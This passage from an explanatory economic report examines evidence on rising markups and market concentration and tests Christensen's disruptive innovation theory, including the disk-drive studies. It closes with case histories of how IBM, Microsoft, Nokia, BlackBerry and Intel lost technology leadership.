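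The other main evidence for growing market power comes from markups, the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of making one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 1.2 in 1980 to 1.6 in 2016. Company accounts don't record the cost of one more unit, so economists have to infer the markup. One method is to take an input that the firm can easily vary, such as labour, and divide its elasticity (the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of it) by its share of revenue. If the elasticity is 0.8 and the firm spends 50% of its revenue on the input, the markup is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

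The elasticity is difficult to estimate. Suppose the firm replaces some of its workers with software, and labour falls to 40% of revenue. A researcher who still uses an elasticity of 0.8 will conclude that the markup has risen to 2. But if the change has also reduced the elasticity to 0.64, the markup is still 1.6.

In Autor and colleagues' results for manufacturing, the size of the increase in markups depends heavily on the method. The average markup rose from about 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012 when they estimated elasticities, but only from 1.31 to about 1.53 when they compared sales with total costs. With every method, the average rose much faster than the markup of the typical firm, which barely changed or even fell in some versions. The largest firms accounted for most of the increase. The superstar hypothesis predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if a few leaders had gained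 the power to raise prices.

If market power had grown throughout the economy, profits should probably have grown too. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, concluded that the evidence on concentration, markups and mergers doesn't show a widespread decline in competition. According to ITIF's *Evidence Does Not Suggest Competition Has Declined and Antitrust Policies Need Overhaul*, they found that domestic profits were about 10% of GDP in 1960 and 10.8% in 2020, while profits from abroad rose from under 1% to almost 4%. Simcha Barkai, however, subtracted the return that investors require on their capital and found that the remaining profits had risen as a share of GDP. Critics writing in The Sling, a publication on competition policy, objected that Shapiro and Yurukoglu could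 never find rising concentration with their way of assessing evidence.

### Local markets, narrower products and imports

National concentration can rise while customers get more choice. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one separately owned café, so the largest firm has 10% of national sales. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half of each town's sales, the largest firm's national share rises to 50%, but each town has two competing cafés instead of a monopoly.

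Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that national concentration rose and local concentration fell as large firms expanded into more places. Their figures come from a commercial database whose sales data other economists have questioned, so the size of the local decline is uncertain.

*Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2023) found that concentration fell in narrowly defined markets too. It used an annual survey of which brands American consumers chose in 466 product markets. Between 1994 and 2019, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the median market fell from 2,362 to 2,045, equivalent to going from 4.2 equally large firms to 4.9. Concentration was still high, with 44.4% of the markets meeting US regulators' definition of "highly concentrated".

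The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), adds that concentration rose when measured across broad sectors that combine many products. The researchers attribute this to efficient firms being able to enter each other's markets more cheaply. If so, part of the national rise comes from large firms challenging one another. But their survey covers only consumer goods and services, so it can't show whether the same happened in markets such as business software.

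The U.S. Census Bureau released its latest economic census figures, for 2022, in April 2025 (*New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available*, 2025). ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025) compared them with the 2017 figures for 889 industries. The average share of the four largest firms rose only from 34.3% to 34.6%. ITIF, which opposes broader antitrust action, seems to have given every industry equal weight regardless of size. Averages weighted by sales can look very different. According to the Federal Reserve (2023), the weighted average rose by 18.9 points in retail and 8.8 points in information industries between 1997 and 2017, but by only 1.5 points in manufacturing.

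Imports also affect measured concentration. For 297 industries, nearly all in manufacturing, ITIF added imports to the size of the market and subtracted exports. This lowered the top four firms' average share in 2022 from 42.6% to 36.6%, and turned a rise of 0.4 points since 2017 into a fall of 2 points. The adjustment probably lowers the share too much in some industries, because it seems to count every import as a competitor's product, even goods that a leading American firm makes abroad.

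Average concentration can stay stable while individual technology markets change a lot. In "web search portals and all other information services", the four largest firms' share rose by more than 35 percentage points in five years. The Census Bureau redefined this category between the two censuses, which may explain some of the increase. ITIF argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT have probably begun to reduce the search companies' share since the second census. The next census will cover 2027, so there are no official concentration figures yet to test this claim.

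### Intangible investment

Economists call spending on software, data and brands intangible investment, and much of it is a fixed cost. If a logistics system costs $10 million a year and saves $1 on every unit sold, a firm that sells 50 million units a year gains $40 million a year from it. A rival that sells 5 million would lose $5 million a year by installing the same system, even if the leader gave it the designs.

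Maarten De Ridder built a model around this kind of cost in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024). Firms that are good at using intangibles have low costs per unit, so they can undercut even a newcomer with a better product, which discourages others from entering. In the model, the spread of intangibles raises productivity at first but later slows its growth.

This is close to Bessen's explanation for falling displacement rates. It blurs the distinction between superstar firms and barriers to entry, because an efficient leader can also be entrenched. Autor and colleagues found some related evidence in patent citations. Concentration rose more in industries where new knowledge seemed to spread more slowly. If early citations, those made within five years of a patent, were 10 points less of an industry's total, its concentration typically grew by 3.3 points more. Concentration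 could also slow the spread of knowledge, if concentrated industries have fewer firms able to build on a leader's inventions.

### Large firms' share of novel patents

In *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that mega firms have pursued new kinds of technology in recent decades. We might expect large firms to leave such technology to others if they were profiting mainly from protected positions. The researchers defined mega firms as the 50 listed companies with the highest sales each year. They counted a patent as novel if it was the first to combine two categories of technology, as in Nike's 2006 application for a system that put wireless transmitters in shoes and clothing.

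| Mega firms' share of US patent applications | 1980 | 2001 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel patents | 16% | 9% | 18% |
| Breakthrough patents | – | 21% | 39% |

Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs most from earlier patents while resembling later ones. About two-thirds of the rise in mega firms' share of novel patents came from their filing more patents of every kind, and the rest came from a greater tendency to file novel ones. Braguinsky and colleagues think cash is part of the reason, because experiments often fail and large companies have built up more money to pay for them. Within five years, 42% of novel patents had led to no further patents using the same combination.

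These results count against the view that very large firms avoid new technology, but they don't show that the firms are secure. The 50 companies in 2016 were not the same as in 1980, and a company can use a novel patent either to defend its own market or to compete in someone else's. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates have suggested that the largest patent holders build "thickets" of patents that keep competitors out. Counting only novel patents should exclude some purely defensive ones. Other companies could also build on mega firms' ideas, since mega firms accounted for a similar share of the follow-on patents to their own inventions as other firms did to theirs.

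### Concentration and entrenchment

Autor and colleagues also measured turnover directly by following the 500 largest listed American companies by worldwide sales. Of the companies on the list in 2000, 66% had been on it five years earlier. For the 2015 list, the figure was 82%. This is much better evidence of entrenchment than a rise in the top firms' share, though it is limited because the list mixes unrelated markets.

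Concentration has been a poor guide to turnover among leading firms over longer periods. The top 1% of corporations held 85% of corporate assets in the 1970s, 93% in the 1990s and 97% by the 2010s. Turnover rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, then fell by the 2010s.

High concentration doesn't reliably lead to higher concentration. ITIF identified 113 industries in which the four largest firms had at least 60% of sales in 2017. By 2022, their share had risen by 10 percentage points or more in eight of these industries and fallen by at least that much in 12.

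Concentration data are more useful for ruling out entrenchment than for proving it. If the four largest firms in a properly defined market together have 15% of sales, none of them dominates it, however long they have been there. Firms with a combined share of 80% may be entrenched, but their customers may also be ready to switch to a better product.

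## Tests of the theory of disruptive innovation

In the 1990s Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that well-run firms can lose their lead because they listen to their best customers. His explanation became one of the best-known ideas in business. If firms often lose their lead this way, a leader with better technology, more money and good managers may still be insecure.

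### What the theory claims

An incumbent normally improves its product each year in the ways its best customers want. Christensen called these improvements sustaining innovations. In time the product improves beyond what ordinary customers can use, which he called overshoot. An entrant then offers a product that is worse by the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or more convenient. The incumbent could make this product too, but doesn't, because its best customers don't want it and the profits look small. The entrant sells to the least demanding customers, or to people who had never bought such a product, and keeps improving its product until it can take the main market.

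People now use "disruption" for almost any upheaval in business. In *Disruptive Innovation* (2018), Christensen, McDonald and colleagues found 66,773 articles using the theory's terms in general-interest publications between 1993 and 2016, and 133 in management journals. Under the theory, a new product that incumbents' best customers prefer from the start is a sustaining innovation, however radical it is, and incumbents should do well with it. The same technology can be sustaining for one firm and disruptive for another. Mail-order companies, for example, could use the internet to run their existing business more profitably, but shops could not.

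### The disk-drive evidence

Christensen developed the theory by studying makers of hard disk drives. His 1993 article *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* describes the industry's early leaders as large, integrated firms of the kind Chandler had studied. Seventeen firms made drives in 1976, and by 1995 all but IBM had failed or been bought. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen used data on every drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994 to find out why.

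Clayton Christensen first guessed that technology had changed too fast for established disk-drive makers, but the data didn't support this. These firms led every sustaining change, even the most difficult. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, which let each disk hold more data. Only four of about sixty entrants in the mid-1980s tried to start with thin-film heads, and all four failed.

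The top disk drive makers lost their lead when drives got smaller. The table compares typical drives in 1981, when makers of minicomputers (mid-sized office machines) used 8-inch drives and the 5.25-inch drive was new.

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
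| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 MB, so the 10 MB, 5.25-inch drive was useless to them. Desktop computer makers bought it because it was light and cheap enough for their machines. Its capacity then grew by about 50% a year, while the capacity of a typical minicomputer's drive grew by about 25%. At those rates, a drive that starts at 10 MB catches up with demand that starts at 40 MB in about seven and a half years, when both have reached roughly 220 MB. Only one of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives.

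The makers of 14-inch drives for mainframes had already failed in the same way. Two-thirds of them never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest introduced one about two years after the entrants did. Their 8-inch drives performed as well as the entrants', so engineering wasn't the obstacle.

Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive as an entrant in 1980, then made a similar mistake. By early 1985 its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes, which held 20 MB. Its customers wanted 40 to 60 MB, so its executives cancelled the project. Two years later a new firm, Conner Peripherals, began selling 3.5-inch drives, mostly for portable and small desktop computers, and had $113 million in revenue in its first year. Seagate started shipping its own in 1988.

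Incumbents had no such trouble with the 2.5-inch drive. An entrant launched it in 1989, but Conner, an incumbent, had 95% of the market by the end of 1990. Christensen argues that this change was a sustaining one because Conner's existing customers, the laptop makers, wanted a smaller drive. His explanation is reasonable, but he classified the change after he knew who had won.

The industry was risky for entrants as well as incumbents. Entrants as a group led each disruptive change, but 109 of the 129 firms that entered after 1976 failed.

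### Why the incumbents were late

*Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (King and Tucci, 2002) studied 174 disk-drive makers from 1976 to 1995 and found that firms with more experience of making and selling drives were more likely to enter new markets. If close ties to existing customers held firms back, the most experienced firms should have been the least likely to enter. Instead, a firm with one standard deviation more experience had almost twice the odds of entering the next market in the following year. Firms generally sold more if they entered, and experience added to their sales in the new market. King and Tucci inferred that managers had entered when their firms had the skills to benefit.

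King and Tucci's finding is evidence against Christensen's explanation, since the most experienced suppliers should have been the most captive to their existing customers. It does not contradict his basic observation, because he compared incumbents with entrants, while they compared incumbents with one another. They also counted an incumbent as having entered even if it arrived two years late. Andrew King has also cited a 2000 book on the industry by McKendrick, Doner and Haggard, *From Silicon Valley to Singapore*, as contradicting the theory's basic predictions.

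Incumbents might also have delayed to protect their existing sales, rather than through poor judgement. A firm that sells 5.25-inch drives loses some of those sales when it introduces a 3.5-inch drive, which is known as the replacement effect. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured this effect separately from pre-emption, which should make incumbents hurry, and from any difference in the cost of innovating.

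Igami's 2013 draft describes the method. It uses prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers replaced one size of drive with the other, and therefore how much of its old business an incumbent stood to lose. Igami used this to estimate what each firm would earn with any given number of competitors, then found the innovation costs that best explained when firms adopted the new drive, waited or left. Finally, Igami simulated the industry again with one force removed at a time. In the table, the gap is the difference between the percentages of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of 1981–1998.

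| Simulation in the 2013 draft | Gap between entrants and incumbents |
|---|---|
| All three forces | 10.3 points |
| No replacement effect | 5.3 points |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 points |
| Same innovation cost for both | 51.7 points |

The replacement effect accounts for about half of the gap in the draft and at least 57% in the published version. Pre-emption and the incumbents' cost advantage explain none of the delay, because both made incumbents faster. Without pre-emption the gap would have been 59% wider, and without the cost advantage it would have been five times as wide.

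Igami notes that entrants may have been better at the innovation itself, despite incumbents' cost advantage. An entrant's costs include setting up a business, and it could recover most of that expense by selling the business later.

Christensen had considered the replacement effect and thought it secondary. Conner's drives went into new kinds of computer, so Seagate could have sold similar drives for those computers without losing existing sales. In Christensen's view, incumbents' fear of losing sales came true only because they waited until entrants attacked their main market. Igami chose these two sizes because both competed in desktop computers, so the estimate is less informative about the early portable market where Conner began.

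Igami's model also assumes that managers foresaw demand perfectly and understood how their rivals would act. It therefore shows that even far-sighted managers would often have been late, but not that Seagate's managers were far-sighted. Still, much of the delay that looks like organisational inertia could be a sensible reluctance to compete with the company's own product.

### The theory outside disk drives

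Christensen argued that statistical tests were too crude and that the theory should be judged by detailed case histories. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh responded in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They asked 79 experts about 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had presented in two books as examples of disruption. To avoid leading the experts, they didn't mention the theory until the end of each interview.

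| Element of the theory | Cases that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Seven of the 77 cases, including Amazon and the software firm Salesforce.com, met all four elements of the theory. If the elements were unrelated, we would still expect four or five cases to meet all of them by chance. The elements therefore occurred together only slightly more often than expected by chance, which is a poor result for a theory in which each element is supposed to lead to the next.

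Many cases didn't fit the theory for simple reasons. Local butchers in the nineteenth century weren't steadily improving when the big meatpackers replaced them. American law schools couldn't move most of their teaching online without risking their accreditation. Department stores and mail-order catalogues coexisted. One doctor rejected the idea that surgery had gone beyond what patients needed, because the risk of death can't be too low.

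*Debating Disruptive Innovation* contains separate responses to the study by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere objected that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries, that the theory has more than four elements, and that over 40 articles had already tested or challenged it. The small number of experts is a weakness, because many of the verdicts must rest on one person's judgement. Random mistakes should roughly cancel out across 77 cases. But overshoot is hard to judge in any industry, and experts who doubt that a product can ever be too good would all err in the same direction.

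In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, the economist Joshua Gans proposed counting the cases differently. He would keep only the 53 in which incumbents were improving their products, because the theory is about well-run firms. He would ignore whether incumbents had overshot their customers' needs, since a firm can meet those needs exactly and still be displaced. He would also require that the incumbent never recovered, a stricter test than whether it floundered.

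Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot is central because it gives the entrant its opening. He added that Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves, so the sample already favoured the theory. The disk-drive history partly supports Gans on overshoot. To take over in minicomputers, 5.25-inch drives had to become good enough, whether or not 8-inch drives had become better than anyone needed. But without overshoot, the theory loses much of what distinguished it from the general observation that new products sometimes replace old ones.

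King and Baatartogtokh found more ordinary explanations for many of the cases. In at least 40% of them, economies of scale had grown, leaving room for fewer firms. In at least 30%, a new opportunity such as the internet had attracted many entrants. If five incumbents and 95 entrants each try a different business model, and every firm is equally likely to find the best one, an entrant will win 95% of the time, even if no incumbent makes a mistake.

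Other evidence also suggests that disruption in the strict sense is uncommon. King and Baatartogtokh list Sood and Tellis's 2005 study of technological change among several quantitative tests that failed to confirm the theory. The historian Jill Lepore checked Christensen's case histories for The New Yorker in 2014 and found them weak in several respects, according to *Deflating Disruption Theory*, from the Tuck School of Business.

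### Forecasts made with the theory

Fitting a theory to past cases is easier than forecasting new ones. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned in the 1990s that disk-drive firms were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive, and that firms that stayed with 2.5-inch drives would lose to new competitors. Gary Marks, an executive at Conner, disagreed in public, and they told him he was making the mistake they had described. At first the evidence seemed to support them. By 1995 entrants had 98% of the market for 1.8-inch drives, whose largest early use was in portable heart monitors. But this niche was worth only $130 million and never grew into the main market, and by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives.

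Christensen also used the theory to play down the iPhone's prospects. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) reports that he later decided the iPhone was disruptive after all, but to personal computers instead of phones. That may be accurate, but it means the same product can be sustaining or disruptive depending on the market it is compared with, and the two classifications lead to opposite forecasts. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but those technologies improved too, and ultrasound remained in specialised uses such as prenatal care.

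In 2004 Christensen and two co-authors published forecasts based on the theory for six industries, and Christensen and colleagues count four of them as right. If each was a yes-or-no forecast, coin tosses would get at least four right about a third of the time.

Raynor ran a better test, using 48 business proposals that Intel had funded through an internal venture programme. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes classified each proposal from its business plan. They predicted that a sustaining innovation would succeed if Intel was already established in its market, and that a disruptive one would succeed if Intel had set up an independent unit to pursue it. The theory improved the predictions by a statistically significant amount. Raw accuracy would have been a poor measure, because only about 10% of the ventures survived, so predicting failure for all 48 would have been right about 90%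 of the time.

Raynor then gave business students at three universities six of the plans, with the names disguised, and asked which ventures had survived. At first their results matched the overall survival rate. After basic instruction in the theory, they judged six more and did significantly better. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The test also measured whether ventures survived rather than whether they displaced a market leader. King thinks the Intel results might support only the simpler idea that firms are better at sustaining innovations.

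A teaching case that Christensen co-wrote shows the risk of relying on the theory. A start-up planned a very thin camera, and its managers hoped that established companies would ignore it. One of those companies noticed and launched a better camera, which drove the start-up out of the market.

### Failing to see a threat and being unable to respond

Gans reviewed the 77 cases and distinguished incumbents that could have responded from those that could not, because of regulation or because the threat came from too far outside their business. An airline that wanted to copy a low-cost rival, for example, would have needed different aircraft, airports and staff, so its managers might have fully understood the threat and still had no good response. Gans thinks the theory is useful only for incumbents that could have responded. But he is wary of excusing managers too easily, and doesn't accept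 that BlackBerry was helpless against the iPhone.

Seagate doesn't fit neatly into either group. It saw the 3.5-inch drive coming and could build it, but misjudged how many people would want one. Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers, which Christensen and colleagues describe, also found that seeing the threat isn't enough. Newspapers whose executives regarded digital media as a threat put more money into it, but their old routines still hindered them. One paper that set up a separate digital business from the start kept its lead.

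Christensen and colleagues treat such exceptions as refinements. In their later version of the theory, an incumbent can survive by creating an independent unit. That version also explains the incumbent's retreat more simply, based on models by Ron Adner and others. Both firms seek higher profits, so the entrant moves up into the incumbent's market while the incumbent moves further up to avoid it. *Disruptive Timing* presents a formal model in which an entrant can delay or even prevent the incumbent's response by choosing when to enter.

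These refinements make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If an incumbent survives, a defender of the theory can say it organised itself correctly, and if an entrant fails, the defender can say its product was sustaining all along. To test the theory, someone has to classify the innovation before the outcome is known, as the researchers did with Intel's proposals. The definition is still unsettled, and Konno (2026) proposed a new one after reviewing 149 documents on the theory.

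### How much of the theory survives

The theory began with a sound observation, that incumbents were slow to adopt new sizes of disk drive. In Igami's data on five sizes, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind entrants. The claim that disruptors displace leaders "nearly every time" is wrong even for Christensen's own examples. Managers' failure to look beyond their best customers probably explains some of the delays, but the replacement effect explains much of the best-measured delay, and it can slow a firm even when its managers recognize the new product's potential.

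Christensen's less famous finding may be more useful for judging whether a leader will last. Disk-drive incumbents stayed ahead through every change that gave their existing customers more of what they wanted, even when the change was radical, expensive and took years to develop. New technology was most dangerous to them when it first sold to other customers. Christensen wrote that no other industry had changed as rapidly and relentlessly as disk drives, so leaders elsewhere have probably faced that danger less often.

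## Technology leaders that lost their position

IBM, Microsoft, Nokia, BlackBerry and Intel all had money, skilled engineers and a dominant product when their markets changed. Most saw the change early enough to respond, so ignorance isn't a good explanation for why they lost their position.

| Leader | Position near the peak | What changed | When managers saw it | Main response | How long the loss took |
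|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Dominated computing in large organisations | Personal computers (PCs) | By 1980 | Its own PC, in 1981 | Set the PC standard, then lost it within about ten years |
| Microsoft | Over 90% of PC operating systems | Phones became people's main computers | Before the iPhone | A new phone system, in 2010 | Never led in phones |
| Nokia | 49% of smartphones in 2007 | Touch-screen phones built around software | About a year before the iPhone's launch | Improved its old system while developing a new one | Agreed to sell its phone business six years after the iPhone |
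| BlackBerry | 21% of smartphones in 2009 | The same | 2007 | A touch-screen phone in 2008, a new system in 2013 | Stopped making phones seven years after its peak |
| Intel | Over 90% of server processors in the mid-2010s | TSMC's factories overtook its own, and AI ran on graphics processors | Announced manufacturing delays in 2015 | Bought AI chip start-ups and offered to make other firms' chips | Lost its manufacturing lead in about three years |

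### IBM's personal computer

IBM's entry into PCs began very well. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, trace it to a small group in Boca Raton, Florida, whose job was to follow developments in small computers. IBM had recently tried to compete with Digital Equipment Corporation's smaller machines, but its product was a compromise between too many divisions and sold badly. This time the chief executive let the PC group ignore the usual procedures. Any senior manager who objected had to travel to headquarters immediately to defend the objection, and nobody did so in the following year.

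IBM's PC group bought standard parts, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. It published technical details so that other companies could make compatible software and equipment, and it sold the machine through shops. IBM officially forecast sales of just over 200,000, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had more than $4 billion in revenue and would have been the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

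The PC division's success caused trouble with the rest of IBM. IBM's sales force resented losing commissions when its customers bought PCs from Sears. After the PCjr, a cheaper home model, failed publicly and a later model had faulty disk drives, mainframe managers worried that corporate customers would start to doubt IBM's reliability in general. The PC division lost its direct line to the chief executive in 1983 and its control of retail sales in January 1985.

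IBM later required new PCs to go through its normal consultations. The resulting machines were reliable, but expensive and late. Compaq, which made IBM-compatible machines, was the first to sell a PC with Intel's 80386 processor. IBM then launched a line of PCs with a proprietary design. Its large-systems managers liked the design because it would help PCs get data from mainframes, but few PC buyers needed this yet, and their old expansion cards didn't fit. In 1988 Compaq and other rivals agreed on an alternative that accepted the old cards. By the early 1990s Microsoft's Windows defined the standard PC.

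Buying parts from other firms let IBM enter the PC market in time to set a standard. For this reason, Bresnahan and colleagues disagree with the popular explanation that IBM gave the market away by letting Intel and Microsoft supply the most important parts. They think IBM's loss of technical leadership became inevitable once its PC division lost its independence. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because Compaq had no mainframe business to protect and still lost first place in PCs to Dell. IBM might have kept its lead for longer with an independent division, but making PCs to an open standard was a difficult business for any leader.

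### Assets that two businesses have to share

An established firm should have an advantage in a new market because it can use its existing brand, customers and sales staff. Economists call this an economy of scope. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the same assets can also produce diseconomies of scope, which are the extra costs of running both businesses in one firm.

A firm can't easily keep separate reputations for its old and new businesses, even if it gives each its own factory and sales team. IBM's mainframe customers wanted predictable upgrades and high reliability, while PC buyers wanted good-enough machines quickly. Whatever the PC division did affected what people thought of IBM as a whole.

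Suppose a firm's old business earns 100 a year. A new business would earn 10 if it could use the firm's name freely, but this would cost the old business 8, leaving the firm with 102 in total. If the old business controls the name, it keeps its 100 and the new business earns 5, for a total of 105. The managers would therefore be right to give the old business control of the name. An entrant has no old business to protect. The firm's choice would look bad if the new market later grew to ten times the size, but the managers have to choose before they know whether it will.

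This conflict differs from the replacement effect because the old business can lose money even if none of its customers switch to the new product. At IBM, the conflict began years before PCs threatened mainframe sales. It also explains why an independent unit, Christensen's remedy for disruption, may not work for long. The unit can have its own staff, offices and suppliers, but it still shares the firm's name.

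### Microsoft, the internet and phones

Microsoft had a similar conflict in the 1990s. In April 1994 some employees proposed making a web browser. Senior managers turned them down, partly because they expected to earn more from a proprietary online service, MSN. A year later Netscape's browser was spreading rapidly, and Bill Gates saw that software written to run in a browser could make Windows less important. Microsoft set up an internet division that grew to about 4,500 people. By late 1997 its browser was nearly as good as Netscape's.

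Microsoft's browser division wanted its product on every computer, including Macs and PCs running old versions of Windows. The Windows division wanted it only on the newest version, to give people a reason to upgrade. While Netscape was a threat, the browser division usually won. Microsoft even gave America Online a place on the Windows desktop in return for distributing the browser, although this hurt MSN and many of its staff left.

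Microsoft won the browser market, using contracts that became part of a federal antitrust case. It then put the browser under the Windows division, and many of its internet specialists left. Other companies went on to lead in search, online shopping and social networking. Bresnahan and colleagues are reluctant to call Microsoft's decision to move the browser a mistake, because Windows and Office were "the two largest profit streams ever created".

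Internal conflict is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's failure in phones. Microsoft had sold phone software for years before Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. In 2010 it started again with Windows Phone, which couldn't run apps written for its earlier phone software. By then developers were writing mainly for the iPhone and for Google's Android, and people wanted phones that had those apps. The indirect network effect that protected Windows on PCs now worked against Microsoft. Google also let phone makers use Android for free, while Microsoft charged for its system, as it had on PCs. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off about $7.6 billion related to the purchase the following year.

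### Fear at Nokia

Nokia was slow to match the iPhone even though its managers knew what was coming. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) is based mainly on 76 interviews with Nokia managers, engineers and outside experts. One manager said that Nokia had a good description of the iPhone about a year before it came out. The chief executive gave touch screens high priority and raised them at every executive meeting. Nokia still didn't launch a touch-screen phone until October 2008, or a high-end one to match the iPhone until October 2010.

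The study attributes much of the delay to fear. Top managers feared Apple, Google and their own investors, so they demanded faster work. Middle managers feared their bosses, some of whom had a reputation for shouting and pounding tables. Those who said a schedule was impossible risked their careers. Some hid bad results from usability tests or built demonstrations that faked progress. The top managers had little expertise in software and couldn't easily tell that the reports were too optimistic. They kept putting resources into the next phones instead of the operating system those phones would need.

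Nokia's public statements made this worse. One top manager knew that the company's Symbian operating system had to be replaced, but feared that saying so years before a replacement was ready would damage sales and morale. Executives therefore played down the iPhone in public, which helped convince their own staff not to worry about it. Confidence in Nokia was another asset that the old and new products had to share.

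Sales figures were also reassuring. The table shows each company's share of smartphones sold, from figures that Vuori and Huy collected.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 49% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| BlackBerry | 10% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Apple | 3% | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| HTC | 3% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Nokia's share of the smartphone market fell by almost a third between 2007 and 2010, but its annual smartphone sales still rose because the market more than doubled.

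Former Nokia employees mostly agreed with the study's account. Of 23 interviewees who saw the model, 21 thought it was accurate. When Vuori and Huy sent a summary to 331 managers, 37 replied in writing and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. But the interviews took place after Nokia had failed, when people had good reason to look for someone to blame. Vuori and Huy tried to reduce this problem by asking about specific events and checking the answers against documents from the time. A harder problem is that they studied only Nokia. Steve Jobs also had a reputation for berating employees, but Apple still made the iPhone. Fear may do more damage when the people in charge can't judge the technology for themselves.

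Adopting Android, as some people think Nokia should have done, did not guarantee a phone maker's success. Samsung did very well with it, but HTC, which made the first Android phone, later lost nearly all of its market share, and LG closed its phone business in 2021. Nokia survived by moving into network equipment. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes this change.

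### BlackBerry

BlackBerry's market share doubled in the two years after the iPhone appeared, so its managers had even less reason to panic than Nokia's. BlackBerry phones had physical keyboards and secure email, which corporate technology departments liked. The company released a touch-screen phone in 2008, but many buyers returned it. It didn't release a new operating system until 2013, and by then Apple and Android had most of the apps and users.

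BlackBerry also had a popular messaging service, which it kept off rival phones until October 2013. The service might have become a large business if it had been available to everyone sooner, but it was one of the main reasons people bought BlackBerry phones, so releasing it more widely could have hurt phone sales. This looks like the conflict at IBM and Microsoft, where the needs of the existing business also determined how the company used a valuable asset. BlackBerry stopped making its own phones in 2016.

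### Intel's factories and AI processors

Intel lost two leads for different reasons. For decades it designed processors and made them in the world's most advanced factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) only makes chips that other companies design. In the mid-2000s Intel turned down the chance to make the iPhone's processor because Apple offered less than Intel expected it to cost. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said the cost estimate was wrong and sales were a hundred times what anyone had expected.

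Enormous orders for phone chips later helped TSMC pay for new factories and gain experience. Intel also had serious technical problems. It had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre manufacturing process in about 2016 but didn't reach volume production until 2019. TSMC reached volume production with a comparable process in 2018.

Intel's main product, the general-purpose processor, was poorly suited to training AI. Training neural networks requires doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which graphics processors do better. Intel had been developing a graphics processor but cancelled its planned release in 2009, before many people expected such chips to matter for AI. It bought the AI chip start-ups Nervana in 2016 and Habana in 2019, but neither acquisition helped it catch up with Nvidia.

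Since 2021 Intel has tried to compete with TSMC by making chips for other companies. One problem is that many potential customers compete with Intel in processors. They have to trust Intel with their designs and believe that it won't put its own products first when its factories are full.

Intel signed its first outside customer for 18A, its newest manufacturing process, in November 2026, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). Intel didn't name the customer, which will use a version called 18A-P. Microsoft also expanded an agreement to use Intel's chip-packaging technology.

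Intel's older business has meanwhile recovered strongly. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) gives the following figures for the quarter that ended in September.

| | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre and AI | $7.3 billion | +78% |
| PCs and physical AI | $8.1 billion | −5% |
| Manufacturing, including work for Intel itself | $6.7 billion | +58% |
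| Intel as a whole | $16.5 billion | +21% |

The two product businesses account for $15.4 billion of the total. That leaves about $1.1 billion for everything else, including outside manufacturing customers, so Intel's factories still mainly make Intel's own products.

Intel's data centre business grew at its fastest rate in 15 years, and the company couldn't make enough server processors to meet demand. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that the share price still fell by around 16% after the results, which came with a weak profit forecast. Intel had made the shortage worse. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) notes that it cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. By December, some manufacturing customers were considering buying shares in Intel to secure future supply, according to *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity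 investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026). Intel is growing quickly again, but it hasn't regained its lead over TSMC or become a leader in AI processors.

### When rivals go around a monopoly

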